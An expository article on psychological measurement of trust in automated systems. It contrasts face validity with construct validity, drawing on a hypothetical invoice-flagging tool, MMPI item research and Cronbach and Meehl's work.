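# Face Validity, Construct Validity and the Measurement of Trust in Automated Systems

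## What a trust questionnaire is and what its score is taken to mean

A trust questionnaire is a set of written statements about an automated system, such as an autopilot, a diagnostic program or a chatbot. People rate how much they agree with each statement, and researchers combine the ratings into a score, which they take to measure how much a person trusts the system. Questionnaires about trust in other people came into wide use in the 1970s and 1980s, and research on trust in machines followed soon after. In psychological measurement, a trust questionnaire has face validity if its statements appear to a given group of judges to measure trust, and construct validity if evidence supports interpreting its score as a measure of trust.

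Suppose a company runs an AI tool that flags suspicious invoices. The development team asks 30 users to rate the statement "I can trust the system" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and the mean answer is 4.8. The team then adds a short explanation to each flag. A month later it puts the same statement to 30 users from the same offices, and the mean is 5.4. The team reports that explanations raised trust. Several other things could have produced the rise:

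- Different people answered. If ratings typically lie about 1.2 points from the mean, two groups of 30 will differ by roughly 0.3 through luck alone, and 0.6 is slightly less than twice that.
- Users had another month with the tool, and familiarity might have raised the ratings without any explanations.
- The people who disliked the tool most had stopped using it, so nobody asked them the second time.
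- The same release also made the tool faster, or better at spotting bad invoices.
- Users noticed the new feature, guessed what the team hoped to hear, and obliged.
- Users took "trust" to mean something close by: that they now understood the tool, or that it looked more professional.
- The questionnaire itself pushed answers upwards. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’*, tested the most popular trust questionnaire for this fault. A constant push would cancel out between the two rounds, but a push that grew with the new feature would not.

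The team could largely rule out luck, the extra month, the departed users and the faster release by randomly assigning a few hundred users to versions with and without explanations and changing nothing else. Random assignment would do little about users who answer to please the team or who read "trust" as "understanding", because the explanations themselves may prompt both.

Earlier research does not reliably support the team's conclusion either. In a doctoral dissertation on trust in AI, Scharowski describes the evidence that explanations raise trust as inconclusive. *Decoding Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Aquilino, Di Dio and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 studies and found mixed results. In one study, explanations raised clinicians' trust in an automated diagnosis, but the clinicians relied on the diagnosis less. Explanations did not increase police officers' trust in AI recommendations.

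Even a real rise in trust might be undesirable if the system isn't capable enough to justify it. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) surveyed 96 publications that tried to match people's trust to what a system can do. It excluded studies that, like the invoice team's, only compared trust with and without an explanation, because nobody can judge whether an increase is appropriate without knowing how capable the system is.

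### From ratings to a score

An item is one statement or question that a respondent rates, such as "I can trust the system". The answer options are the response format. Seven points from disagreement to agreement are common, but researchers also use five points or ask for a number from 1 to 100. In psychology, a scale is a set of items whose ratings a researcher combines into one score. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), a study of tools that help people judge AI answers, used a scale of three items: "I could trust the AI tool", "I was confident in the AI tool" and "The AI tool was reliable".

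Researchers prefer several items to one because a careless tick or an odd reading of a single word then has less effect on the score. Several items can also cover more aspects of a complicated attribute. Some items are worded so that agreement indicates distrust. A person who trusts the system should disagree that "The system is deceptive", so the researcher reverse-scores that item before combining it with the others. On a seven-point format, this means subtracting the rating from 8, which turns a 1 into a 7.

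The following ratings, from five people, are made up.

| Person | I can trust the system | The system is dependable | I am confident in the system | The system is deceptive | "Deceptive" after reversal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 7 | 6.0 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 5.0 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4.0 |
| D | 7 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6.0 |
| E | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3.0 |

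The score is the mean of the four items after reversal. For person A that is 6 + 6 + 5 + 7 = 24, divided by 4, or 6.0. If the researcher forgets the reversal, A and B both score 4.5, although A finds the system less deceptive and is more confident in it. The subtraction also assumes that distrust is simply the opposite of trust, which researchers dispute. The five scores average 4.8, while the first item alone averages 5.0. Using one item instead of four therefore changes the average by 0.2 for the same people, a third of the rise that the invoice team reported.

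A correlation measures how closely two sets of ratings rise and fall together. It runs from −1 (one falls exactly as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to +1. The first two items both average 5. The five people's ratings differ from that average by 1, 0, −1, 2 and −2 points on "I can trust the system", and by 1, 1, −2, 1 and −1 points on "The system is dependable". Multiplying each person's two differences and adding the results gives 1 + 0 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7. This sum depends on how widely the ratings spread, so it is divided by a measure of that spread, which is calculated by squaring the differences, adding them up for each item (10 and 8), and taking the square root of the product of the two totals. The correlation is 7/√80, or about 0.78, so people who rated the system as dependable also tended to agree that they could trust it. "I can trust the system" and "The system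 is deceptive" correlate at −0.67 before reversal and +0.67 after it.

Researchers also use correlations to judge reliability, the share of the variation in scores that is consistent rather than random error. Person E may have been interrupted and ticked the wrong box, and C may have been in a bad mood. One check is to ask the same people again after a week and correlate the two sets of scores. A quicker check uses a single sitting and looks at how well the items agree with each other. The usual measure of this agreement is Cronbach's alpha, which rises with the correlations between items and with the number of items. Alpha for the table is 0.91, but the five people are invented, so this only illustrates the calculation. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports an alpha of 0.94 for a widely used 12-item trust scale, in each of two experiments with 270 people.

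An alpha of that size indicates that respondents answered the items consistently. But their answers would have been just as consistent if they had all treated every item as a question about whether they liked the tool.

Trust is a construct, an attribute that researchers infer from answers or behaviour because nobody can observe it directly, so it does not appear in the table. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021), a review of the available methods, treats trust in this way and adds that a rating may hide how trust changes with the task and over time. The invoice team makes an inference when it moves from "the mean answer was 5.4" to "users trust the tool more", and the arithmetic above does not make that inference any more reliable.

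### The attitude behind the word

What a team infers from a trust score depends on how it defines trust. The review *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the definition that AI researchers use most often, which is the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". The agent can be a machine or another person. Trust in this sense is in the user's mind, so it differs from reliance, which is what the user does, and from trustworthiness, which is whether the system deserves trust.

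The last part of the definition is easy to neglect in a study. A paid volunteer who clicks through invented invoices loses nothing when the tool is wrong, so it is unclear whether their rating expresses trust or a guess about how much they would trust the tool if something were at stake. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* used written scenarios about self-driving cars, medical apps and other systems, and ran a pilot study first to check that readers saw some risk in them. The invoice team has an advantage here if its users are responsible for the payments they approve.

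Measuring trust matters because both too much and too little of it cause problems. People who trust a system beyond its abilities misuse it, relying on it where they should not. Lee and See describe pilots who trusted an autopilot and failed to take over as it crashed their Airbus A320. They also describe the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who did not step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned; the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. People who trust a system too little disuse it, as some paper mill operators did when they rejected automated controllers and gave up the benefits of automation. To prevent either error, a designer needs to know how much users trust the system as well as how good it is. A designer who relies on a faulty measure of trust could make a correction in the wrong direction.

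### How common questionnaires are, and who writes them

Most of the evidence on trust in AI comes from questionnaires. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 89% of publications measure trust in AI this way. The estimate is from *Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Ueno, Sawa and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the field's models and methods.

There are good reasons to measure trust with questionnaires. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) chose them because they are cheap, easy to repeat and better documented than the alternatives. Its participants filled in a 14-item scale at five points in the experiment. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) draws on earlier work to argue that, if trust is by definition an attitude, researchers should ask people about it and use records of behaviour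 to study reliance instead.

It is hard to say how often researchers write their own items, because the reviews count different things. *A Systematic Literature Review of User Trust in AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) covers 23 studies, of which 16 used surveys, and 12 of those 16 (75%) developed their own questionnaires. That figure is probably too high for trust items, since one of the 12 questionnaires collected demographic details and another covered design preferences. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (Benk, Kerstan and colleagues, 2023) examines the 128 most cited studies in a much larger collection, of which 35 (27.3%) developed their own items and 74 (57.8%) used standardised questionnaires. Highly cited studies may well be more careful than average, so the share of studies that write their own items could be larger across the whole field.

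*Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (2025), a more recent review of work on human-robot interaction, reports that 20.6% of the studies used validated tools to measure trust, meaning instruments that someone had tested beforehand. Some of the other studies relied on interviews or behaviour, so the share that used self-written items is below 79.4%. The items themselves vary widely. In a student thesis, *Trust Measurement in Human-Technology Interaction*, Akyurt (2026) extracted and classified 263 trust items from 63 studies published between 2023 and 2026.

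A home-made item is not necessarily bad, but often neither the item nor the idea behind it has had much scrutiny. Aquilino and colleagues found no clear definition of trust in 13 of their 45 studies, and Benk and colleagues found that 56 of their 128 applied no theoretical model of trust. Without a definition of trust, it is hard to tell whether an item measures it.

Three studies from 2026 show how much a trust score can depend on how its items are worded and combined. *Usable Is Not Enough*, an evaluation of a system for reviewing scientific literature, reports a mean of 3.02 for trust in the system's outputs without human checking, and concludes that participants still preferred people to validate the results. That is plausible, but the item combines trust with a condition, and a user could think highly of the system and still believe that someone should always check a literature review.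 *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, on health information from chatbots, averages 11 items into one figure for general trust. The items cover beliefs about the AI as well as intentions to rely on it, share information with it and follow its advice, so two people with different beliefs and intentions could get the same score. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* measures general trust with a single item on how trustworthy the participant would rate an advisor, which is arguably a question about the advisor's qualities.

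These are all reasonable questions, and the answers may well reflect trust. Suppose the invoice team repeated its study with random assignment, several hundred users and a 12-item scale with an alpha of 0.94, and found the same rise. A sceptical colleague could still suggest that the explanations had raised scores by making the tool more likeable or by giving users a sense of understanding it. What evidence would justify concluding that trust rose?

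## Face validity: whether a measure looks right

The invoice team would probably answer that "I can trust the system" is obviously about trust. That answer appeals to face validity, because it relies on the statement looking like a measure of trust.

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), a paper on evaluating AI systems that explain their decisions, defines face validity by an item's wording. An item has "surface" validity if it refers literally and explicitly to what the researcher wants to measure. For example, an item that asks people how smart they think they are compared with the average person looks like a good measure of self-perceived intelligence, but a much worse measure of intelligence. Similarly, "I can trust the system" looks suitable for finding out how much trust users report, but less suitable for finding out whether they would let the system approve a payment.

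### Who judges what, and for which purpose

The most exact definition is the one that the Israeli psychologist Baruch Nevo proposed in *Face Validity Revisited* (1985). Karelitz (2013), in *Using Public Opinion to Inform the Validation of Test Scores*, quotes it in full. It has four parts, given here with the invoice tool as an example:

- The rater is someone who takes the test, a nonprofessional who uses the results, or an interested member of the public. For the invoice tool, these might be a clerk, the finance director and a supplier.
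- The rater judges a single item, a whole test or a set of tests.
- The technique is absolute or relative. A clerk could rate "I can trust the system" on its own, or compare it with "The tool looks professional".
- The rating runs from very suitable to unsuitable for the intended use.

Nevo's raters do not include experts. Karelitz adds experts and the test's developers, but notes that testers traditionally treat professional opinion as evidence of content validity.

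A test's face validity can depend heavily on its intended use. Karelitz, who works for the institute that produces Israel's university entrance test, surveyed 11,665 people about it. Of the roughly 8,300 who answered each question, 58% saw a strong relation between the abilities tested in the mathematical section and success in scientific subjects, but only 8% saw a strong relation with success in the humanities. A claim that a test "has face validity" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who judged the test and for what purpose.

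Nevo also presented data suggesting that researchers can measure face validity reliably. An earlier study of a related judgement supports this. In *Subtle-obvious ratings of MMPI items*, Christian, Burkhart and Gynther (1978) asked 138 students to rate how clearly each statement in the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI) pointed to a psychological problem. The MMPI is a set of 566 true-or-false statements that clinicians use to assess mental illness. Some statements appear twice, so the researchers could check whether the students rated them the same way both times. The reliability was 0.98 for "true" answers and 0.91 for "false" answers, and the ratings of men and women correlated at 0.94 and 0.90. So people can agree closely about how an item looks, though they could still be wrong about what it measures.

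Current studies often use a simpler procedure. In *Psychometric assessment of the Persian translated version*, a study of a questionnaire on medical students' readiness for AI, ten students rated the importance of each item from 1 to 5. The researchers multiplied the proportion of students who gave an item 4 or 5 by the item's average rating, and accepted items that scored above 1.5. This threshold is low enough that an item can pass when most students rate it only 3. If four students rate an item 5 and the other six rate it 3, the average is 3.8 and the score is 0.4 × 3.8 = 1.52. The students also answered a slightly different question from Nevo's, because someone can think a topic is important without thinking that the item measures readiness.

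### Why Mosier distrusted the term

Nevo was responding to an old complaint. In *A Critical Examination of the Concepts of Face Validity* (1947), the American psychologist Charles Mosier objected that testers used one term for several different claims. He separated four:

- Validity by assumption: the items seem, by common sense, to bear on the attribute, so the author takes the test to be valid without collecting evidence.
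- Validity by definition: the test is a sample of the very performance that interests the tester, as when a typing test consists of typing.
- Appearance of validity: the test looks relevant to the people who take it, which is a desirable addition to evidence that it works.
- Validity by hypothesis: similar tests have worked before, so the tester uses this one provisionally and checks it later.

A typing test needs little defence as a measure of typing, and a provisional test is fine as long as somebody checks it. Validity by assumption is the troublesome kind. Newfields (2002), in *Challenging the notion of face validity*, quotes Mosier's warning that the notion is "glib and comforting" to people who lack the time, resources or competence to demonstrate validity in another way, and "gratifying to the ego of the unwary test constructor". The invoice team's answer is an example of validity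 by assumption, unless the team plans to test the item.

Mosier famously wanted to banish the term "face validity" to "outer darkness". Karelitz thinks later readers misunderstood him, because he objected to the term's vagueness and did not tell researchers to ignore how tests look. Mosier's final advice was that anyone tempted to use the term should describe in full what they mean by it.

Researchers have not taken that advice. In *Construct, Face, and Predictive Validity of Parkinson's Disease Rodent Models*, face validity mainly means the similarity between an animal's symptoms and those of the human disease. *Test-retest reliability of behavioral and computational measures of advice taking under volatility* (2024) uses the term for the finding that participants rated an adviser as more helpful when the adviser really was. That check is useful, arguably more so than asking whether the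 task looks right, but it compares ratings with a known fact and doesn't involve anyone's impression of the measure. In an editorial, Allen, Robson and Iliescu (2023) attribute some of the confusion about face validity to these differences between fields. They defend the notion and try to clarify what it is and how psychologists could measure it.

### Content validity is about coverage

A judge can find every item in a questionnaire plausible and not notice that half the subject is missing. Content validity is the degree to which the items cover the whole of a defined domain and nothing outside it. Sireci and Faulkner-Bond (2014), in *Validity Evidence Based on Test Content*, quote an early definition by Lennon (1956), who asked how well a person's answers represent the answers they would give across all the situations that interest the tester. The textbook chapter *Content validity* uses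 a 1995 definition by Haynes, Richard and Kubany, which requires the elements of a test to be relevant to the construct and representative of it. People can often judge relevance by reading an item, but they need to know what the domain contains to judge whether the items represent it.

Suppose the invoice team writes four items on whether the tool is accurate, reliable, consistent and dependable. The clerks agree that all four are about trust. But Lee and See's definition also refers to the person's own goals, and a tool could be accurate and dependable while serving somebody else's, for instance by flagging the invoices of its manufacturer's competitors more readily. None of the four items covers this, and a clerk judging them one at a time has no particular reason to notice the omission.

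Removing items that look odd can reduce what a measure covers. *Development and Psychometric Evaluation of the Critical Reflection Competency in Delirium Care* (2026) describes a scale for intensive-care nurses. After experts reviewed the draft, ten nurses judged its face validity, and the researchers removed two items. One was about whether nurses reflect on how well their care fitted a delirious patient's values, cultural beliefs and identity. If that is part of critical reflection, the scale may now look better to nurses but cover less of the competency.

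Some researchers still treat face validity and content validity as the same thing. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026), on measuring social concepts from text, includes a checklist with a single entry for "Face Validity (Content Validity)". A study fully satisfies this entry if experts formally review the instrument or take part in a structured pilot, so it could pass without asking any ordinary respondent how the items look. *Position* (2025), which treats evaluating generative AI as a social science measurement problem, separates the two. It suggests checking face validity by asking a colleague whether the instrument looks reasonable. Anyone may examine content validity too, but that examination goes deeper and often requires people who know the concept or the instruments well.

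### Looking right and being right

Looking right and being right can come apart in both directions, which gives four combinations:

| Measure | Purpose | Looks right? | Is right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing down dictated words | Spelling ability | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching a lesson that inspectors announced in advance | Everyday teaching | Yes | Doubtful |
| Height of a column of mercury | Temperature | No, to someone who has never met a thermometer | Yes |
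| An adult's shoe size | Honesty | No | No |

Popham (1990), in *Face Validity*, describes an American state that observed new teachers in their classrooms before confirming their licences. The public considered this a fair test because the observers watched teachers teach. But the teachers knew the date and time of every visit, and nearly all delivered polished lessons, many of them rehearsed at length. The observers therefore saw how well teachers could teach with notice. Popham calls face validity the perceived legitimacy of a test and considers it a political matter. The 1985 edition of the American testing standards did not endorse it as a form of evidence.

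The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl used the thermometer as an example in 1955. A column of mercury does not look or feel like heat. People first had reason to take it seriously because it matched their own sense of temperature, rising when things felt hotter and falling when they felt colder. But touch can be inconsistent. A metal railing feels colder than a wooden bench on the same winter morning, and lukewarm water feels hot to a hand that has just been in snow. The thermometer gives consistent readings in these cases, and the readings fit what physicists know about how heat moves and when substances melt or boil. When touch and thermometer disagree, people now believe the thermometer. Most would also say that it looks like an instrument for measuring temperature, which shows that face validity depends on what the judges have learned.

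*Measurement and Fairness* (2019) calls face validity a "sniff test" and a prerequisite for establishing construct validity. A thermometer can pass this test because the paper applies it to the measurements, not the instrument. Somebody puzzled by a tube of mercury could still find it plausible that the readings are higher in July than in January. But a correct reading can look wrong, as the railing and the bench show. The paper also says, more carefully, that implausible measurements are "unlikely" to be valid in other respects. An implausible result is therefore a good reason to investigate a measure before deciding whether to discard it.

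Turner (1979), in *The concept of face validity*, argued on philosophical grounds that the usual contrast between face validity and construct validity is logically defective. As Karelitz summarises the argument, some tests must be face valid for other tests to be construct valid. Suppose researchers defend a new trust scale by showing that it agrees with an older one. If the older scale needs the same defence, they have to compare it with a third, and so on. At some point they must accept a measure because it seems plainly to be about the right thing, as early users of thermometers accepted the feeling of warmth. This is a good argument against dismissing face validity altogether. It does not show which plausible measure to start from, however, and the history of the thermometer suggests that researchers should expect to correct their starting point.

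### What a plausible item is good for

Respondents are more likely to cooperate with questions that make sense to them. According to Karelitz, Nevo argued that face validity affects whether people are willing to take a test, how hard they try, how much they resent low scores, and what decision makers, the media and the courts think of the test. The stakes are lower for a trust questionnaire, but a clerk who has to rate whether invoice software is "sincere" may well just tick the middle option.

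Public acceptance of a test can matter even when its critics are wrong. In Karelitz's survey, 72% agreed that the entrance test was carefully and professionally constructed, but 78% thought that its time limit prevented people from showing their true abilities. The institute had found that extra time raised scores but did not change how examinees ranked, so it would not have changed who was admitted. Politicians still tried several times to abolish or change the test, and one bill relied on the false claim that a score depends on who else sits the test that day. Karelitz, whose employer has an obvious interest in the matter, concludes that public beliefs about a test are a source of rival interpretations that its developers should check, a lesson that also applies to trust research.

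There is also evidence that obvious items measure better, at least in personality assessment. The MMPI's developers chose statements by comparing how psychiatric patients and other people answered them. If the two groups answered a statement differently, it could go into a scale even if nobody could explain what it had to do with the illness. Psychologists call such statements subtle. Defenders of subtle statements hoped that people would find it harder to fake answers when they could not tell what a statement was for.

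Worthington (1983), in *The Predictive Validity of Face-Valid and Subtle MMPI Pd Scale Items*, describes the early tests of this idea. Duff (1965) had psychology graduate students guess which of three scales each statement belonged to and which answer counted towards it. He classed statements as subtler if the students found them harder to guess. Over 90% of the obvious statements distinguished hospitalised patients from other people, compared with 40% of the subtlest group. Duff concluded that testers should discard the subtle statements.

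Gynther, Burkhart and Hovanitz (1979), in *Do face-valid items have more predictive validity than subtle items?*, divided one MMPI scale into obvious, neutral and subtle items, and used each part to predict 210 students' answers to a questionnaire about nonconformity. The obvious items predicted best. The subtle items made a smaller contribution of their own, and the neutral items added nothing beyond what the obvious items predicted. This comparison may favour the obvious items, since a student willing to admit misbehaviour in one questionnaire is probably willing to admit it in another.

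Ashton and Goldberg (1973), whose study Worthington also reviews, avoided that problem by comparing test scores with ratings by the respondents' peers. They asked psychology graduate students and novices to write scales for sociability, achievement and dominance. The scales written by the average graduate student and the most skilled novices were as valid as those of the California Psychological Inventory, a professional test with items selected for their statistical performance. The best graduate students wrote scales that were more valid than the professional ones.

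Holden (1982), in *Item Subtlety, Face Validity And The Structured Assessment Of Psychopathology*, treated face validity and subtlety as separate properties. An item had face validity if it seemed relevant to the setting in which people took the test, and was subtle if its content had no obvious link to the construct. When students answered honestly, items with more face validity and less subtlety agreed better with the outside standard, as Holden and Douglas Jackson had found for ordinary personality traits in 1979. A possible exception was constructs that Holden called more accessible, for which subtle items tended to do better.

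On the whole, obvious items predicted better. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to ask about trust directly, but it does not show that an untested item will work. The obvious MMPI items had already distinguished patients from other people, so Duff and Gynther's team compared two kinds of item that had both passed an earlier test. Ashton and Goldberg's study is closer to the invoice team's situation because its novices wrote items from scratch. However, only the most skilled novices' items matched the professional test, and nobody could have identified those novices without the peer ratings.

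### What a transparent item gives away

If respondents can see what an item measures, they can also see which answer would look good. Christian, Burkhart and Gynther found that the obviousness of an MMPI item correlated at −0.78 with its desirability, so the more plainly an answer pointed to a psychological problem, the less people would want to give it. In the invoice office, the pressure is towards agreement, because a clerk whose manager chose the tool can easily work out which answer to "I can trust the system" will cause no trouble.

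Subtle items may not protect a test against faking. When Wales and Seeman (1969) asked hospital patients to answer the MMPI as if they were healthy, the patients' scores improved on the obvious items but moved towards illness on the subtle ones. Wales and Seeman thought the subtle items really indicated good adjustment and were scored the wrong way round. If so, the patients had successfully given healthier answers to both kinds of item, even though their scores might seem to show that the subtle items had detected the faking. Holden tested subtle items more directly by giving students advance information about the test and a reason to distort their answers. Scores generally became less valid, and the disguised scales were no more valid than the transparent ones.

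In *Validity of the MMPI Subtle Items*, Hollrah, Schlottmann and colleagues (1995) reviewed the research on these items and found conflicting results, serious problems of method and no strong support for them. They still thought it too early to remove the items from the test. The invoice team would probably gain more by making the answers anonymous than by disguising the questions.

Popham gives a more extreme case of transparency. Teachers who wanted promotion had to submit a portfolio of lesson plans, tests and exercises, a requirement outsiders considered obviously relevant. Under pressure from the teachers' union, officials published the detailed scoring criteria, and the union supplied guidelines and models. Applicants then assembled portfolios that were certain to earn full marks. The portfolios looked as relevant as before, but their scores could no longer be used to tell who could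 produce good teaching materials.

Judges can also share the author's blind spots. *Measurement and Fairness* says that income would most likely have face validity as a measure of socioeconomic status. But a retired person with a small pension and a large fortune would score low, and a panel of salaried researchers might not think of such a person. Similarly, a colleague who has worked on the invoice tool for a year is likely to read "trust" the way the team does. Newfields borrows the phrase "faith validity" for the belief that a test is fine without empirical evidence, and regards face validity as a matter for marketing. That goes too far, given how well obvious items did against subtle ones, but researchers established that by comparing the items with patient groups and peer ratings, not by looking at the items.

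Face validity is evidence about the people who judge a measure. If ten clerks find "I can trust the system" clear and relevant, the team has some reason to expect that other clerks will take it seriously. If the finance director approves of the item, she will probably accept the results. If trust specialists check the full questionnaire against a definition, their opinion is evidence about its coverage. These judgements don't test the sceptical colleague's suspicion that explanations had raised the ratings by making the tool more likeable. Every clerk could consider the item a perfect question about trust and still give it a higher rating because they had come to like the tool.

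## Construct validity: testing what a score means

The sceptical colleague suspects that explanations raised the trust ratings by making the invoice tool more likeable. To test this, the team needs situations where trust and liking should lead to different results. Suppose half the clerks in a training exercise used a version that missed more bad invoices but was just as pleasant to use. Once those clerks noticed the errors, a measure of trust should fall sharply and a measure of liking should fall less. Tests of construct validity rely on this kind of evidence.

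### A dispute over a test of values

Psychological tests spread through American schools, hospitals and businesses after the Second World War, and were often used by people with little training. The American Psychological Association (APA) was then writing its first code of ethics, but its ethics committee could not settle technical questions about how to use tests. So in 1950 the APA set up a Committee on Test Standards, chaired by Cronbach.

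In an early draft, the committee criticised the Study of Values, a questionnaire that Gordon Allport and Philip Vernon first published in 1931. It was meant to measure six attitudes. People with the "theoretical" attitude supposedly pursued truth by reason, but most of the items asked whether they approved of clear thinking and took an interest in scientific subjects. A lawyer or historian with a passion for theory had no way to show it, while someone who only enjoyed the mechanical side of research could score high. The committee objected that the test came with no evidence that these answers reflected a deep disposition.

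Allport came across the draft by chance in 1951 and wrote to Cronbach to protest. He argued that the test was not meant to predict people's occupational interests, but that it did so anyway. That would not answer the complaint about the test, because a test could identify future chemists by asking who likes chemistry without measuring anybody's devotion to truth. The committee dropped the example from its final report, which the APA approved in 1953 and published in 1954, but it kept the underlying problem and named it construct validity. Meehl and a colleague had first formulated the idea while considering projective tests, in which people interpret ambiguous material such as inkblots.

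### Why one standard of comparison is not enough

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explained construct validation by comparing it with three older ways of validating a test. In predictive validation, the tester checks scores against a later outcome, such as whether clerks still use the invoice tool after six months. Concurrent validation uses an outcome measured at about the same time, for example to show that a short questionnaire can replace a long one. Both are forms of criterion validity. Content validation checks that the items are a fair sample of a defined domain. Construct validation is necessary when no outcome or domain adequately defines the attribute being measured.

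An employer who hires people by their scores on a test with wooden blocks doesn't need construct validity, only evidence that the scores predict how well people do the work. A psychologist who wants to know whether a habit of counting dots in a drawing test indicates "compulsive rigidity" does need it. The obvious standard is a psychiatrist's rating of the patient, but Cronbach and Meehl imagine a psychiatrist who, when questioned, admits that the patient was rather easy-going and that the rating of "rigid" rested partly on seeing him straighten a crooked desk blotter. It is hard to see why straightening a blotter should be a better sign of rigidity than counting dots. If several tests and the psychiatrist's rating all correlate, they probably reflect something in common, but the correlations don't justify treating any one of them as the standard for the others.

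The invoice team would have the same difficulty if it chose a single standard for trust. It could count how often clerks act on a flag without checking it, but clerks also skip checks for reasons other than trust, such as wanting to finish work on a Friday afternoon. Cronbach and Meehl instead propose making many imperfect comparisons and asking which interpretation of the score accounts for all of them. A test may eventually become more credible than the judgements first used to support it, as the thermometer did.

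### Predictions that fit together

The comparisons come from what Cronbach and Meehl call a nomological network. "Nomological" means lawful, and the network is the set of laws, exact or statistical, in which a construct occurs. Some laws link one construct to another ("people who trust a system intend to rely on it"), some link a construct to something observable ("people who trust a system check its output less often"), and some link observable things to each other. Some of the laws must involve observations, or nobody could test them. Cronbach and Meehl say the network gives the construct its meaning, so an incomplete network leaves the meaning vague.

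People who disagree about the network will disagree about what the evidence shows. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, so the same findings convince one that a test measures aggressiveness and the other that it does not. This could also happen with trust. A researcher who regards warm feelings towards a system as part of trust would welcome a high correlation between a trust scale and a liking scale, while one who regards them as separate would worry about it.

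Cronbach and Meehl illustrate the method with an imaginary test, X, proposed as a measure of proneness to anxiety. Students' scores on X correlate at 0.50 with how much their palms sweat when told they have failed a psychology exam. This is consistent with X measuring anxiety, but X could also be measuring academic aspiration, since ambitious students have more to lose by failing. The table gives the other correlations in the example and the results we would expect under each interpretation.

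| Compared with test X | Correlation | If X measures anxiety | If X measures academic aspiration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweating after news of a failed exam | 0.50 | Positive | Positive |
| Fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness | 0.45 | Positive | Near zero |
| Loss of mental efficiency caused by painful electric shocks | 0.55 | Positive | Near zero |
| An existing anxiety questionnaire | 0.68 | Positive | Near zero |
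| Social class, career aims and values | Negligible | Near zero | Positive |

The last row is the strongest evidence against the idea that X measures academic aspiration. Ambitious students should differ from others in their career aims and values, and probably in their social background, but X is unrelated to all of these. Other results support the idea that X measures anxiety. Patients with an anxiety disorder have the highest average score, followed by depressed patients, people without a diagnosis and psychopaths. Sweating at the threat of failing psychology also correlates at 0.60 with sweating at the threat of failing mathematics, so the reaction isn't specific to one subject.

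Cronbach and Meehl conclude that one can have "substantial confidence" in the anxiety interpretation, provided the theory of anxiety accounts for the positive correlations and predicts no correlation where none was found. But the results rule out only the rival interpretations they contradict. A test of general unhappiness might produce much the same pattern, because the depressed patients score second highest. To separate unhappiness from anxiety, a researcher would need another comparison, perhaps with people who are unhappy but calm.

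Besides examining correlations, researchers can compare groups that a theory implies should differ. Louis Thurstone and Ernest Chave did this when they showed that church members and people who did not go to church scored differently on a scale of attitudes to the Church. A perfect separation would have been suspicious, because some people attend without enthusiasm. Researchers can also change something and see whether scores respond, as in the training exercise with the less accurate tool, or ask people to think aloud as they answer. If clerks rating "I can trust the system" mostly talk about its tidy screen, their ratings may reflect the screen's appearance, which the team could not have learned from correlations.

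Cronbach and Meehl wanted researchers to estimate, at least within limits, how much of the variation in scores the construct explains, rather than declare a test valid or invalid. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. Suppose researchers define creativity as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 16% of the reliable variation in the creativity scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with success at a practical problem that requires creativity, 36% is a tentative minimum for the share that reflects creativity. The true figure appears to lie between 36% and 84%, a wide range but more informative than calling the test valid.

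### When a prediction fails

Suppose the invoice team predicts that clerks with higher trust scores will double-check fewer flags, and finds no correlation. The questionnaire may measure something other than trust. The number of double-checks may be a poor sign of trust, perhaps because the auditors require a second look at every large invoice. Or the theory may be wrong, and clerks double-check flags out of professional pride however much they trust the tool. Cronbach and Meehl warn that a missing correlation alone cannot show whether the fault lies in the test, the other measure or the theory of the construct.

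The team has to decide what to repair, and it will be tempted to protect whatever took the most work. Cronbach and Meehl remark that the decision depends partly on how much saving the test is worth "to the investigator's ego". Whatever the team changes, they require it to collect fresh data before publishing the new version, because a repaired theory will fit the results that prompted the repair. Until then, the failure is a reason not to use the questionnaire for decisions.

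Stating predictions in advance makes it harder to explain failures away. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which introduced a scale for people's tendency to monitor automation too little, predicted a moderate correlation, not a high one, with an older scale on the same subject. The older items concerned trust in particular machines, while the new ones concerned relying on automation under a heavy workload. But "moderate" is vague enough to leave some room for reinterpreting the result. *On Nomological Validity and Auxiliary Assumptions*, which discusses theories of health behaviour, recommends giving an expected size or range for each important relation, so that nobody can count a trivially small effect as a success.

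### Separating the attribute from the method

Trochim, in *The Nomological Network*, considers the network a possible philosophical foundation but not a practical method for assessing a measure. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, came closer to a method by asking for two kinds of evidence. Convergent evidence shows that a score relates strongly to other measures of the same construct, and discriminant evidence that it relates clearly less to measures of different constructs. They also pointed out that every test combines an attribute with a method of measuring it, and that both affect the score. In 1920, for example, the psychologist Edward Thorndike found that ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated at 0.63 with ratings of their voices. It seemed more likely that a good general impression had influenced both ratings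 than that intelligence and voice quality were so closely related.

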